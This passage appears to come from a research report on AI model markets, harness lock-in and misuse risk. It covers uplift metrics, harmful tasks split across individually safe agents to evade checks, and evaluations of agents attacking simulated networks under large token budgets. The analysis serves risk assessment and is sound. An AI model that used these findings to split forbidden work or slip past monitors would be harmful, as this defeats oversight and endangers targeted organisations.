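| Routing and lower cost | No | Only with retesting | Mostly customers |
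| Private evaluations | Moderately | Yes, if kept up to date | The owner |
| Usage data | Yes | Usually | Whoever can train a model on it |
| Integration into customers' systems | Yes | Yes | Whoever controls the platform |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | The owner of the customer relationship |
| A model trained with its harness | Yes | Yes, for a company that trains the next one | The model developer |

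**Routing and private evaluations.** Savings from routing are easy to copy and depend on prices that suppliers set. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5 mini, a cheap model popular for high-volume work, to shut down on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) lists prices for the recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, and a cheaper alternative, GPT-6 Luna. A job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $4.50 with GPT-5 mini, $15 with Terra and $1.50 with Luna. The operator's bill for that job either more than triples or falls by two thirds, depending on whether Luna is good enough for it.

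A company with its own tests can evaluate a new model in an afternoon. Competitors can't copy tests built from its customers' real requests and past mistakes unless they have similar customers, and each new model gives the company another reason to run them. The company has to update the tests, because models eventually pass the old ones, and store them somewhere it controls. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists OpenAI's Evals dashboard and Agent Builder among the features that OpenAI was retiring on 30 November 2026. The advantage is probably modest, because good tests prevent bad purchases and releases but customers don't pay for them directly. There is no public evidence linking private tests to margins or customer retention.

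**Usage data.** Cursor's sale is the best-known evidence that usage data has value. Sacra says a motive for the purchase was Cursor's records of how developers accept and edit suggested code, and Bao cites a post in which Musk credited Cursor's data with a marked improvement in recent versions of Grok. Musk was buying the company at the time, and he gave no comparison with a version trained without the data. By contrast, *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the economic consultancy Charles River Associates, found that generative AI largely lacked the feedback loop familiar from search and social media, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product.

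The two findings concern different periods and different kinds of product. A chatbot maker learns little from many conversations because it can't tell whether the answer was right, whereas a code editor can record whether the developer kept the code. Even so, Cursor needed large amounts of computing power to turn its records into a better model, which SpaceX had. Anthropic and OpenAI can presumably learn from their own coding products, so the data may be scarce but not unique to Cursor.

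How a company uses its data affects whether the advantage lasts. A company can fine-tune a supplier's model, which means training it further on the company's own examples. But fine-tuned versions of GPT-5 stop working the day OpenAI shuts down GPT-5, as TecAdmin explains. The company keeps its examples but must pay to train again on a new base model, which may do as well without them.

**Integration and distribution.** A system connected to a customer's files, permissions and approval rules is hard to replace, and a new base model does not make the integration work obsolete. *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) describes how the database company Oracle created this kind of lock-in on top of an open standard. Any database could run SQL, the standard query language, but Oracle also offered PL/SQL, a more convenient language of its own. Customers wrote decades of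 business rules in PL/SQL, so they would have had to rewrite those rules to leave Oracle. An AI platform could do the same by supporting open tool connections while storing workflows, permissions and work histories in its own format.

Coding agents might weaken this kind of lock-in, since they can increasingly help rewrite old code for a new system. The customer would still have to test the result and retrain its staff.

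Distribution is the ability to reach customers who already buy a company's other products. Microsoft launched Agent 365, which finds and governs a company's AI agents, at $15 per user per month and bundled it into a $99 licence, according to AI Central's *The Platform Shift Picks Up Steam*. Agent 365 can detect competitors' agents, including Claude Code, on employees' computers, and Microsoft planned to let it block unapproved ones. Few harness makers could match that position. But Cursor and Claude Code still won developers even though Microsoft owned VS Code, the editor that Cursor improved upon. Distribution seems to help more in selling to a company's security department than to individual programmers, who can try a new tool in minutes.

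**Models trained with their harness.** Only a company that can train models can fit a model to its harness, and it can repeat the training with every release. This is therefore the only source of advantage in the table that depends on the base model but lasts when that model is replaced. Two earlier results suggest that the effect can be large: one model's gain from Polar's training inside Codex, and Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own context management.

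But the pairing doesn't guarantee a lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, did better in Goose than in Codex. Others can also train an open-weight model in a public harness, as Polar did. The advantage is probably greatest when the model developer keeps the important part of the harness private.

### Is the harness the part that lasts?

Some writers think the harness is the lasting asset, while others expect open harnesses to make it a commodity. Others expect better models to take over its functions, and still others expect model developers to take the profit by selling applications themselves.

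Messer makes the first case in his title, which advises companies to rent models and own the harness. He co-founded Collective[i], one of the businesses he offers as an example. The venture capitalist Tunguz makes a similar argument. AI Central reports that Anthropic's engineers credited Claude Code's rise as much to its harness as to its model, but Anthropic sells both. Most of these advocates have something to gain, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

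Their best independent support comes from the tests in which a good harness still helped the newest models on open-ended work. But a company can often get that gain from a free harness. Messer's argument also depends on a company's own harness staying ahead of the free ones, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

AI Central's *The Former Monopoly of Convenience* (2026) gives evidence that coding harnesses are a commodity. It counts more than thirty released in the first half of 2026, most of them built around the same standards. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools, released in November 2024. Two others cover instruction files and how a harness calls a model. The free harness OpenCode connects to more than 75 model providers and has 7.5 million monthly users, though the newsletter doesn't give a source for these numbers. Developers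 can change models by editing one line of a settings file.

AI Central's evidence does not support its conclusion that value has moved from the model to the harness. The same standards also let a developer change the harness while keeping the tool connections and instruction files. With thirty competing products, some of them free, harness makers are unlikely to have much pricing power. Their remaining advantage is that a developer may well pay for an agent whose behavior suits them. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval before each edit, while Codex can run unattended for hours. But competitors can offer both modes.

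Companies that sell models also have a reason to keep harnesses cheap, because customers who get a good harness for free can spend more of their budget on model calls. This may be part of why OpenAI publishes Codex's code and Anthropic gave MCP away. A company whose only product is a harness has to compete with free products from its own suppliers.

The case for absorption begins with an argument from Anthropic's engineers, paraphrased in AI Central's *The Platform Shift Picks Up Steam*, that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that those assumptions become outdated as models improve. Anthropic therefore designed its Managed Agents service around stable connections between the session record, the control loop and the place where code runs, so that it could replace each part separately. The drop in harness gains on routine bug repair fits this account. OpenAI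 also promoted GPT-5.5 partly for recovering from errors mid-task, which harnesses previously had to manage.

Johan Land's system, which was built on other companies' models, led only briefly on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles. It was in first place on 3 February 2026 with 72.9%. On 12 February, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a product of the model developer Google, overtook it with a reported 84.6%.

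The two scores don't show that a better base model made Land's techniques unnecessary. Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that spends extra computation on hard problems, and Google has described it as exploring several ideas in parallel, so Google may have been doing inside its product some of what Land did outside. The scores also don't show how well Land's system would have done with Deep Think as one of its parts. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the plain new model, Deep Think, and Land's system with the new model on the same puzzles, and report the cost of each. The cause hardly matters to an outside developer hoping to sell such a system, because customers could soon buy a higher-scoring one from Google.

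### From cheap switching to lock-in

The fullest statement of the fourth view is *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur. It argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to earn lasting profits from selling access to models, and will therefore move into applications and make it harder for customers to leave. The argument does not depend on today's losses, which Narayanan and Kapur consider a poor guide to the mature industry.

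One argument starts from four features of the market for AI models: leading models are similar, their developers have similar costs, customers can switch easily, and sellers can change prices at will. Economic theory predicts intense price competition under these conditions. Suppose two companies each spend $2 to produce a million tokens and charge $3. If their products are identical, either can take the whole market by charging $2.90, and the other can respond by charging $2.80. The undercutting stops only near $2, where neither company could recover what it spent on training. Economists call this result the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to remove nearly all the profit.

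Narayanan and Kapur then compare AI with six industries that needed heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and aviation. Competition or regulation reduced most of the builders' profits, while their customers gained. Telecom companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion in market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of revenue as profit. Cloud companies partly protected their profits by making it costly to move data and services elsewhere, and the chip maker TSMC did so by gaining a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

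Enterprise software has done much better, with gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur attribute this to three properties: an extra copy costs nothing to make, customers find it hard to leave, and a product stays useful long enough to repay its development. AI companies fall short on the first, since every request uses computing, and on the third, since they retire models within a few years. The second is the easiest for them to build, so Narayanan and Kapur expect them to lock customers in deliberately, through applications, staff and software embedded in customers' operations, and contracts or formats that make switching harder.

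Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*. They see three groups forming, around Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google. They argue that each group can use its capital to charge low prices while customers are choosing suppliers, then rely on switching costs to keep those customers.

The theory's first premise fits the market only partly. AI Central lists the Chinese model LongCat-2.0 at $2.95 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 at $30, although their developers report nearly equal scores on SWE-bench Pro, 59.5% and 58.6%. If the models were interchangeable and switching were free, GPT-5.5 should have almost no buyers at that price. Either the benchmark doesn't measure differences that customers care about, or they have other reasons to stay with GPT-5.5. Security rules, reliability and distrust of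 Chinese suppliers could all matter.

So far, margins have also risen. In the table, OpenAI's figures come from leaked financial statements reported by Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's come from TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company and period | Revenue | Costs deducted | Share of revenue left |
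|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $2.65 billion (cost of revenue) | 28% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $7.5 billion (cost of revenue) | 43% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.3 billion (computing and infrastructure) | −98% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | almost $9 billion (computing and infrastructure) | about 45% |

The two companies' margins aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's computing costs may include training, which would make its margin on serving customers higher than 45%, but it may also have other direct costs that would make it lower. Still, neither company's results suggest that prices have fallen to the cost of production. Both margins are well below the 75% typical of enterprise software. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than three times the $5.57 billion left after its cost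 of revenue.

Narayanan and Kapur can answer that demand temporarily exceeds computing capacity. A seller that can't serve the whole market has little reason to undercut its competitor, so prices can stay high until more data centres open. This is reasonable, but it means current margins can't confirm their forecast either. Their historical comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because two of the six industries they chose at least partly escaped the pattern.

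Their claim that the labs are moving into applications has firmer support. Claude Code overtook Cursor in sales while Anthropic was still supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI sells Codex, and Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs customers' agents, keeps their session records and executes their code. A company that sells a harness but has no model of its own now competes with its suppliers for customers.

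It is much less certain that customers are becoming locked in. *Contested Ground* found in 2025 that businesses were deliberately using several suppliers because earlier technologies had locked them in. A chart in Messer's article shows the share of enterprises using three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%, though he has a stake in that trend. Drawing on Anthropic's filing, Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of the company's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing a few of them could do real damage.

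A company that uses three suppliers may still be stuck with each of them. Its programmers might depend on Claude Code, its office staff on Microsoft's tools and its customer-service team on an agent built with OpenAI's software, and none of that work would be easy to move. Surveys that count suppliers don't measure this dependence. Renewal rates after a price increase would be better evidence, as would the amounts companies have paid to move a working agent from one supplier to another. TheWrap and Muppidi and Hirsch give neither a renewal rate nor a gross margin for Anthropic, and independent figures on the cost of moving agents are missing. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, contracts should lengthen and renewals should hold up even as cheaper models of similar quality appear.

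## How combining models and tools changes misuse risk

A free harness may earn its maker nothing and still be useful to a criminal. Its misuse uplift, as defined earlier, is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the system) − P(success with the best alternative)

Suppose a system gives someone a 30% chance of completing a harmful task. If their best alternative is a search engine that gives them a 5% chance, the system's uplift is 25 percentage points. If they already have an open-weight model in a free harness that gives them a 28% chance, the uplift is 2 points, although the potential victim still faces a 30% risk.

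Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. They recommend giving the control group web search and other ordinary tools, because comparing AI users with people who have no tools would exaggerate the uplift. A ratio allows comparison between very different tasks, but it doesn't show the absolute size of the change, since rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and from 10% to 100% both give a ratio of ten.

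If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made an impossible task possible, which therefore calls for the closest scrutiny. In a small study, the lack of successes could also be luck. If people succeed unaided 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that nobody in a control group of 20 will succeed.

Neither measure counts attempted attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does. Uplift covers only the chance of success. A system that doubled the number of attacks could double the expected harm even if the chance of success stayed the same.

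### How a system can add risk

**Tools supply abilities the model lacks.** If a task needs a step such as running a program, a model without tools cannot complete it, however good it is at everything else. Adding one tool can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the model.

**Checks make long tasks more reliable.** In the earlier example of a 50-step chain, a check that caught half the failures and allowed one retry raised the success rate from 8% to 26%. Checking and retrying works best when failures show up quickly and have minor consequences. A programmer finds out in seconds that code doesn't run, but a laboratory experiment may take weeks to fail. A failed break-in may alert the victim, which makes the next attempt harder.

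**Automation reduces the skill and labour needed for misuse.** In November 2026 the FBI warned that one public agent platform let people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, agents carried out stages of the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the results, as The Indian Express reports in *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*.

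Anthropic picked the report's cases for their novelty, so they can show that less skilled people now run operations that used to need a team, but not how often this happens or whether the best state groups have lost their lead. They are weak evidence that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals, which is how CyberScoop summarises the report's finding.

The labour saved also depends on the order of the steps. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can automate several consecutive steps as one chain. The gains depend on how many steps suit AI and how those steps cluster together. The firm may automate a step that people do better if it sits between steps that AI already handles. The same would apply to a harmful actor. Ten automated steps in a row might need one person to start them and read the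 result, but if manual work interrupted the chain, someone would have to step in at every break.

**Parallel agents allow many attempts at once.** If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so the chance would probably be lower for 100 attempts at the same target. Attacks on 100 different targets partly avoid this problem, but they give defenders more to notice. Google's analysts found that public attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

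### The step that limits the whole

Consider an abstract harmful project with four digital steps, such as finding and analysing information, and one physical step. Each digital step succeeds 50% of the time and the physical step 10% of the time. If all five must succeed and their failures are independent, the chance of success is

0.5⁴ × 0.1 = 0.6%

Now suppose an AI system raises each digital step to 90% and leaves the physical step alone:

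0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 6.6%

The project is about ten times more likely to succeed. But even if every digital step worked perfectly, its overall chance of success could not exceed 10%. The table compares this project with one that has only the four digital steps.

| Success rate of each digital step | Four digital steps only | Four digital steps and one physical step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24.0% | 2.4% |
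| 90% | 65.6% | 6.6% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Raising the success rate of each digital step from 50% to 90% multiplies the overall success rate by 10.5 in both columns, so the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would be the same for both projects. The overall success rate rises by 59 percentage points for the digital project and by 6 for the other.

Cyber misuse is closer to the middle column. Most of the work takes place on computers, where a system can act, check the result and try again, so better models and tools can improve nearly every step. Biological and chemical misuse is closer to the right-hand column because someone has to obtain materials and do skilled work with them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which early language models did not significantly improve access to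 the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet, and adds that information may not be the main barrier.

The 10% ceiling applies to one attempt at the physical step, and it depends on the actor's skill. Five independent attempts would raise it to 41%, though each would take time and materials and risk discovery. For someone who succeeds at the physical step 80% of the time, the same digital help raises the overall chance of success from 5% to 52%. People who already have practical skills may therefore gain more percentage points from an AI system than complete novices do, as long as they were weak at the digital steps. A system that gave useful advice during the physical work would also raise the ceiling.

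Improving the digital steps also makes the physical step matter more. This happens in the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which the failure of any one step ruins the whole product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes another economist, David Autor, as saying that when automation makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In the example, raising the physical step's success rate from 10% to 20% adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall success rate when each digital step succeeds 50% of the time, and 6.6 points when each succeeds 90% of the time. So the case for protecting the physical step, for instance by controlling access to materials, gets stronger as AI improves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI could give meaningful help.

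A smaller uplift can be more dangerous when the harm is more severe. Raising the chance of an epidemic by six percentage points would matter far more than raising the chance of defacing a website by 59 points.

### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A hospital might give one assistant a list of patients' names and appointment times, and another a list of appointment times and diagnoses with the names removed. Neither assistant alone can reveal a particular patient's diagnosis, but someone who can question both can work it out by matching the times. Testing each assistant separately would miss this risk.

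Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. Let one agent have capability u₁ and another have u₂, and let the forbidden result f require both:

{u₁, u₂} → f

Neither agent can reach f alone, so each passes a safety test, but together they can reach it. A model of the system that records only what each capability leads to on its own cannot represent this rule, so anyone relying on it would miss the danger. Spera, who works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on a related checking method, acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations for decades.

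He also examined 900 records of ordinary tasks that used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results together. Such steps are therefore common in everyday work, but the figure doesn't show how many combinations are dangerous.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a system that computes a forbidden function in pieces, although no agent ever requests anything forbidden. A monitor that saw everything the agents saw could in principle catch such cases, but the paper points out that there may be no such monitor, because the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety rules.

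Two experiments found that models or agents working together can complete harmful tasks more often than one working alone. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that two models available at the time succeeded at a harmful coding task 43% of the time as a pair, but only about 3% of the time or less alone. This was the largest gain they measured. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that with four of them, a pair of agents completed more harmful tasks than a single agent did, while with the other two, the pair completed fewer.

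So combining parts can also make a system safer, and a test of one part may overstate or understate the risk of the whole. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends this argument to the people and organisations around the software, and holds that a safety claim about a component means little unless it specifies the context of use. The hospital's two assistants might be harmless if different departments used them and never shared the answers.

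### If the same help is already public

Capable general-purpose harnesses are free to download, so another may add almost nothing to what harmful actors can do. By the definition of uplift, this marginal-risk argument is sound whenever the free harnesses are as good as the new one. Google's November report supports it in part, because the attackers it describes mostly used public frameworks.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine a related argument that AI companies make about their models. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of them would consider weakening their own protections if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues reply that misuse risk would stay the same only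 under certain conditions, three of which are:

- Harmful actors know about the riskier alternative.
- They can switch to it easily.
- Using both together gives them no extra help.

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, citing Jones and colleagues. The first two are at least as doubtful for harnesses. A free harness that suits a model badly can halve the model's score, and an actor without much skill may not know which harness to choose or how to fix it. A polished product that works immediately could provide uplift to that person even if an expert could have built the same thing from free parts.

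Small increases also add up. Suppose the best public system gives an actor a 2% chance of success, and each of the next ten releases adds 2 points. Each developer can truthfully report an uplift of 2 points over what was already available, but after the tenth release the chance is 22%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this pattern and asks developers to state whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

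The tenth system adds 2 points over the previous release, which is roughly what withholding it would prevent. The total increase from the starting point is 20 points, which is closer to what hospitals, banks and governments have to prepare for. A developer who reports only the 2 points leaves out the risk added by earlier releases, which nobody can now withdraw.

Findings about marginal risk also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used the models for this purpose. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security, Google described an attacker's system that found and exploited flaws without human direction. The system was connected to both commercial and locally run models, so it doesn't show what open-weight models could have done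 alone, but the 2024 judgement needs to be reassessed.

### How much of the risk comes from the base model

Popular harnesses that suit a model usually score within a few points of one another, while a much better model can raise scores everywhere. This suggests that the model matters more than the choice among good harnesses. Google's analysts say the cost of premium models and computing is one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Some attackers avoid that cost by stealing other people's access.

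But the comparison between good harnesses leaves out the larger difference between having a harness and having none. It is also impossible in general to divide the risk into a share for the model and a share for the rest. Take these invented success rates:

| | No harness | With a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 10% |
| Stronger model | 15% | 50% |

The stronger model adds 10 percentage points without a harness and 40 with one. The harness adds 5 points to the weaker model and 35 to the stronger. Most of the increase from 5% to 50% comes from combining the stronger model with the harness.

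A new model can increase the risk from every compatible public harness on the day it comes out, without anyone changing the harnesses. Tests of the model in a plain chat window would miss this increase. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, to avoid repeating slow trials with people. The prediction would be too low if the scores came from a poor harness.

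Harmful actors don't always need the strongest model. The Indian Express reports that the cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, appeared only in one case of illicit copying. Tighter controls on Fable and Mythos could explain their near absence, so the cases don't show that harmful actors would have gained little from using them.

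### Defenders and places to check

Defenders can use the same systems, and sometimes they have the advantage. Kapoor and colleagues note that an organisation has better access to its own software than attackers do and can search it for flaws first. But defenders must deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that defence can keep up, though this assumes that organisations invest in the tools and use them.

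That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose an AI system raises an attack's success rate from 20% to 60%, and AI-assisted defence brings it down to 25%. If every target adopts the defence, the uplift is 5 points. If 30% of targets don't, the average success rate across all targets is 35.5%, and an attacker who can identify the unprotected ones still succeeds 60% of the time. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, argues that defenders will have to use agents or risk falling behind, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Google has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such a product, but the arithmetic above supports it.

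Defenders have far fewer options against some kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models had considerably increased the risk of sexual images made without a person's consent, and that plausible defences were hard to find. In biology, the need for physical work slows defenders as well as attackers. AI may help to design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

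A system with more components also has more places where someone could stop harmful work. If four checks each caught 30% of harmful tasks independently, they would catch 76% between them. If they all missed the same tasks, they would still catch only 30%. Such overlap is likely when each check sees only one harmless-looking piece of the task. The checks must also be outside the attacker's control. Someone who runs an open-weight model in their own harness can remove every check inside it, leaving only those run by others, such as the supplier of an online tool or the owner of the computer under attack.

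## Cyber misuse: what agents, tools and larger budgets add

Cyberattacks suit compound systems because an agent can do nearly all of the digital work itself and retry the steps that fail. Security professionals have already written most of the tools, and a model can use them through a harness with a command line. The agent can also tell quickly and without extra work whether many steps succeeded, because a program either runs or crashes and a login either works or fails. This makes retrying far more useful than it would be in a laboratory.

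The effect of a token budget is as hard to isolate as the effects of the model and the harness. A model that keeps repeating a mistake wastes a large budget, and so does a harness that discards what the model has found.

### What a larger budget buys

Until late 2025, stopping a model early in a cyber test made little difference to the result, because most models soon got stuck and stayed stuck. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this changed with the models of November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular ran part of their private tests with much higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Recent models made good use of limits 10 to 50 times the usual size, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to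 50 million.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

An attacker could instead spend 50 million tokens on 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, well above 30%. But the 5% is an average over many tasks. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others also scores 5%, and it would still score 5% after 25 short attempts. Models solved some tasks only late in a long run, which suggests that real models partly fit this pattern and that a short attempt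 has almost no chance on the hardest tasks.

A single attempt is cheap. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure starts high because very short attempts rarely succeed, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again when extra turns only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A criminal with many possible victims has a reason to keep the budget near the point where cost per success is lowest, while someone who wants one particular target may be willing to spend far more.

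In runs of this length, AISI's harness had to keep shortening the history. Older and newer models had the same kind of harness, but the newer ones gained more from a larger budget, which suggests that the ability to use a larger budget comes at least partly from the model. AISI nevertheless says it cannot precisely quantify how much the harness and the model each contributed. To separate the two, it would have to run each model at each budget with and without the shortening tool. The gains may also be specific to cyber work. AISI cites results from METR, a research non-profit, which suggest that gains may not continue at high budgets on all software engineering tasks.

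A low token limit can change the result of a test. For comparisons over time, AISI uses a simple harness and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. According to a note in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks in every attempt under that limit. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth in every attempt.

Even with the limit in place, progress has been fast. AISI tracks the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the models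 solve nearly all of them.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Short tests measure one skill at a time, whereas an attack on an organisation needs many in sequence. AISI therefore builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must get from a starting point to a final goal. The Last Ones is a range with 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it can break in.

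The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its later post on the pace of progress, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a test that AISI ran with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete runs |
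|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed three of ten runs on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, where the first version had failed. Some of these differences could be luck, since a model with a true success rate of 45% could easily complete three or six of ten runs.

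By the earlier formula for a chain, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each of the 32 steps to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. In real runs, failures are less evenly spread. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so one or two hard steps may decide most runs. A modest improvement that gets a model past such a step can take it from completing no runs to completing several.

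Models were still making progress when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so completion rates would probably rise with a larger budget. But the models in the table had the same limit, and AISI generally uses a simple harness, so better models probably account for most of the increase from no completions to six.

AISI published its newest result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber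 range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer version cut both time and cost by roughly 60%.

The two Astra models also built or repaired some of their own tools during the runs. This makes it even harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because a model that can write a missing tool depends less on the tools it is given. AISI did not measure how far a better harness could improve the results, but it expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve them.

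Several features of the test made it easier for the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off, for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A fault in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start, although the models still had no login details. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services.

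The most important omission is probably active defenders. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but nobody, human or AI, was watching for an intruder and responding. The Last Ones had no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack, an agent that never failed a step would still finish only 19% of the time. An agent that needed three tries at each step, with the same risk each time, would finish less than 1% of the time. So the retries that make a large token budget valuable in a simulation can get an attack on a well-monitored network detected and stopped.

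Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-security agency, made a similar point about Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points can be true, since a company may have neither Zero Energy's protections nor a security team.

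### Different harnesses, same model

An attacker who can't get a better model can still change the harness or run several agents together. David and Gervais (2026) tested how much this helps in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They built 20 small programs, each with one deliberate security flaw, and ran five agent designs on them with three models, for a total of 600 runs. A run counted as a success only if the system identified the right flaw and confirmed it with a working test. The designs had the same tools, basic prompts and spending cap per run.

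| Design | Flaws confirmed | Cost per run | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.8% | 2.9 cents | 5.8 cents |
| Three independent agents | 64.2% | 9.2 cents | 14.3 cents |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | 9.7 cents | 21.2 cents |
| Central planner | 36.7% | 4.2 cents | 11.5 cents |
| Planner with a second branch | 51.7% | 8.0 cents | 15.5 cents |

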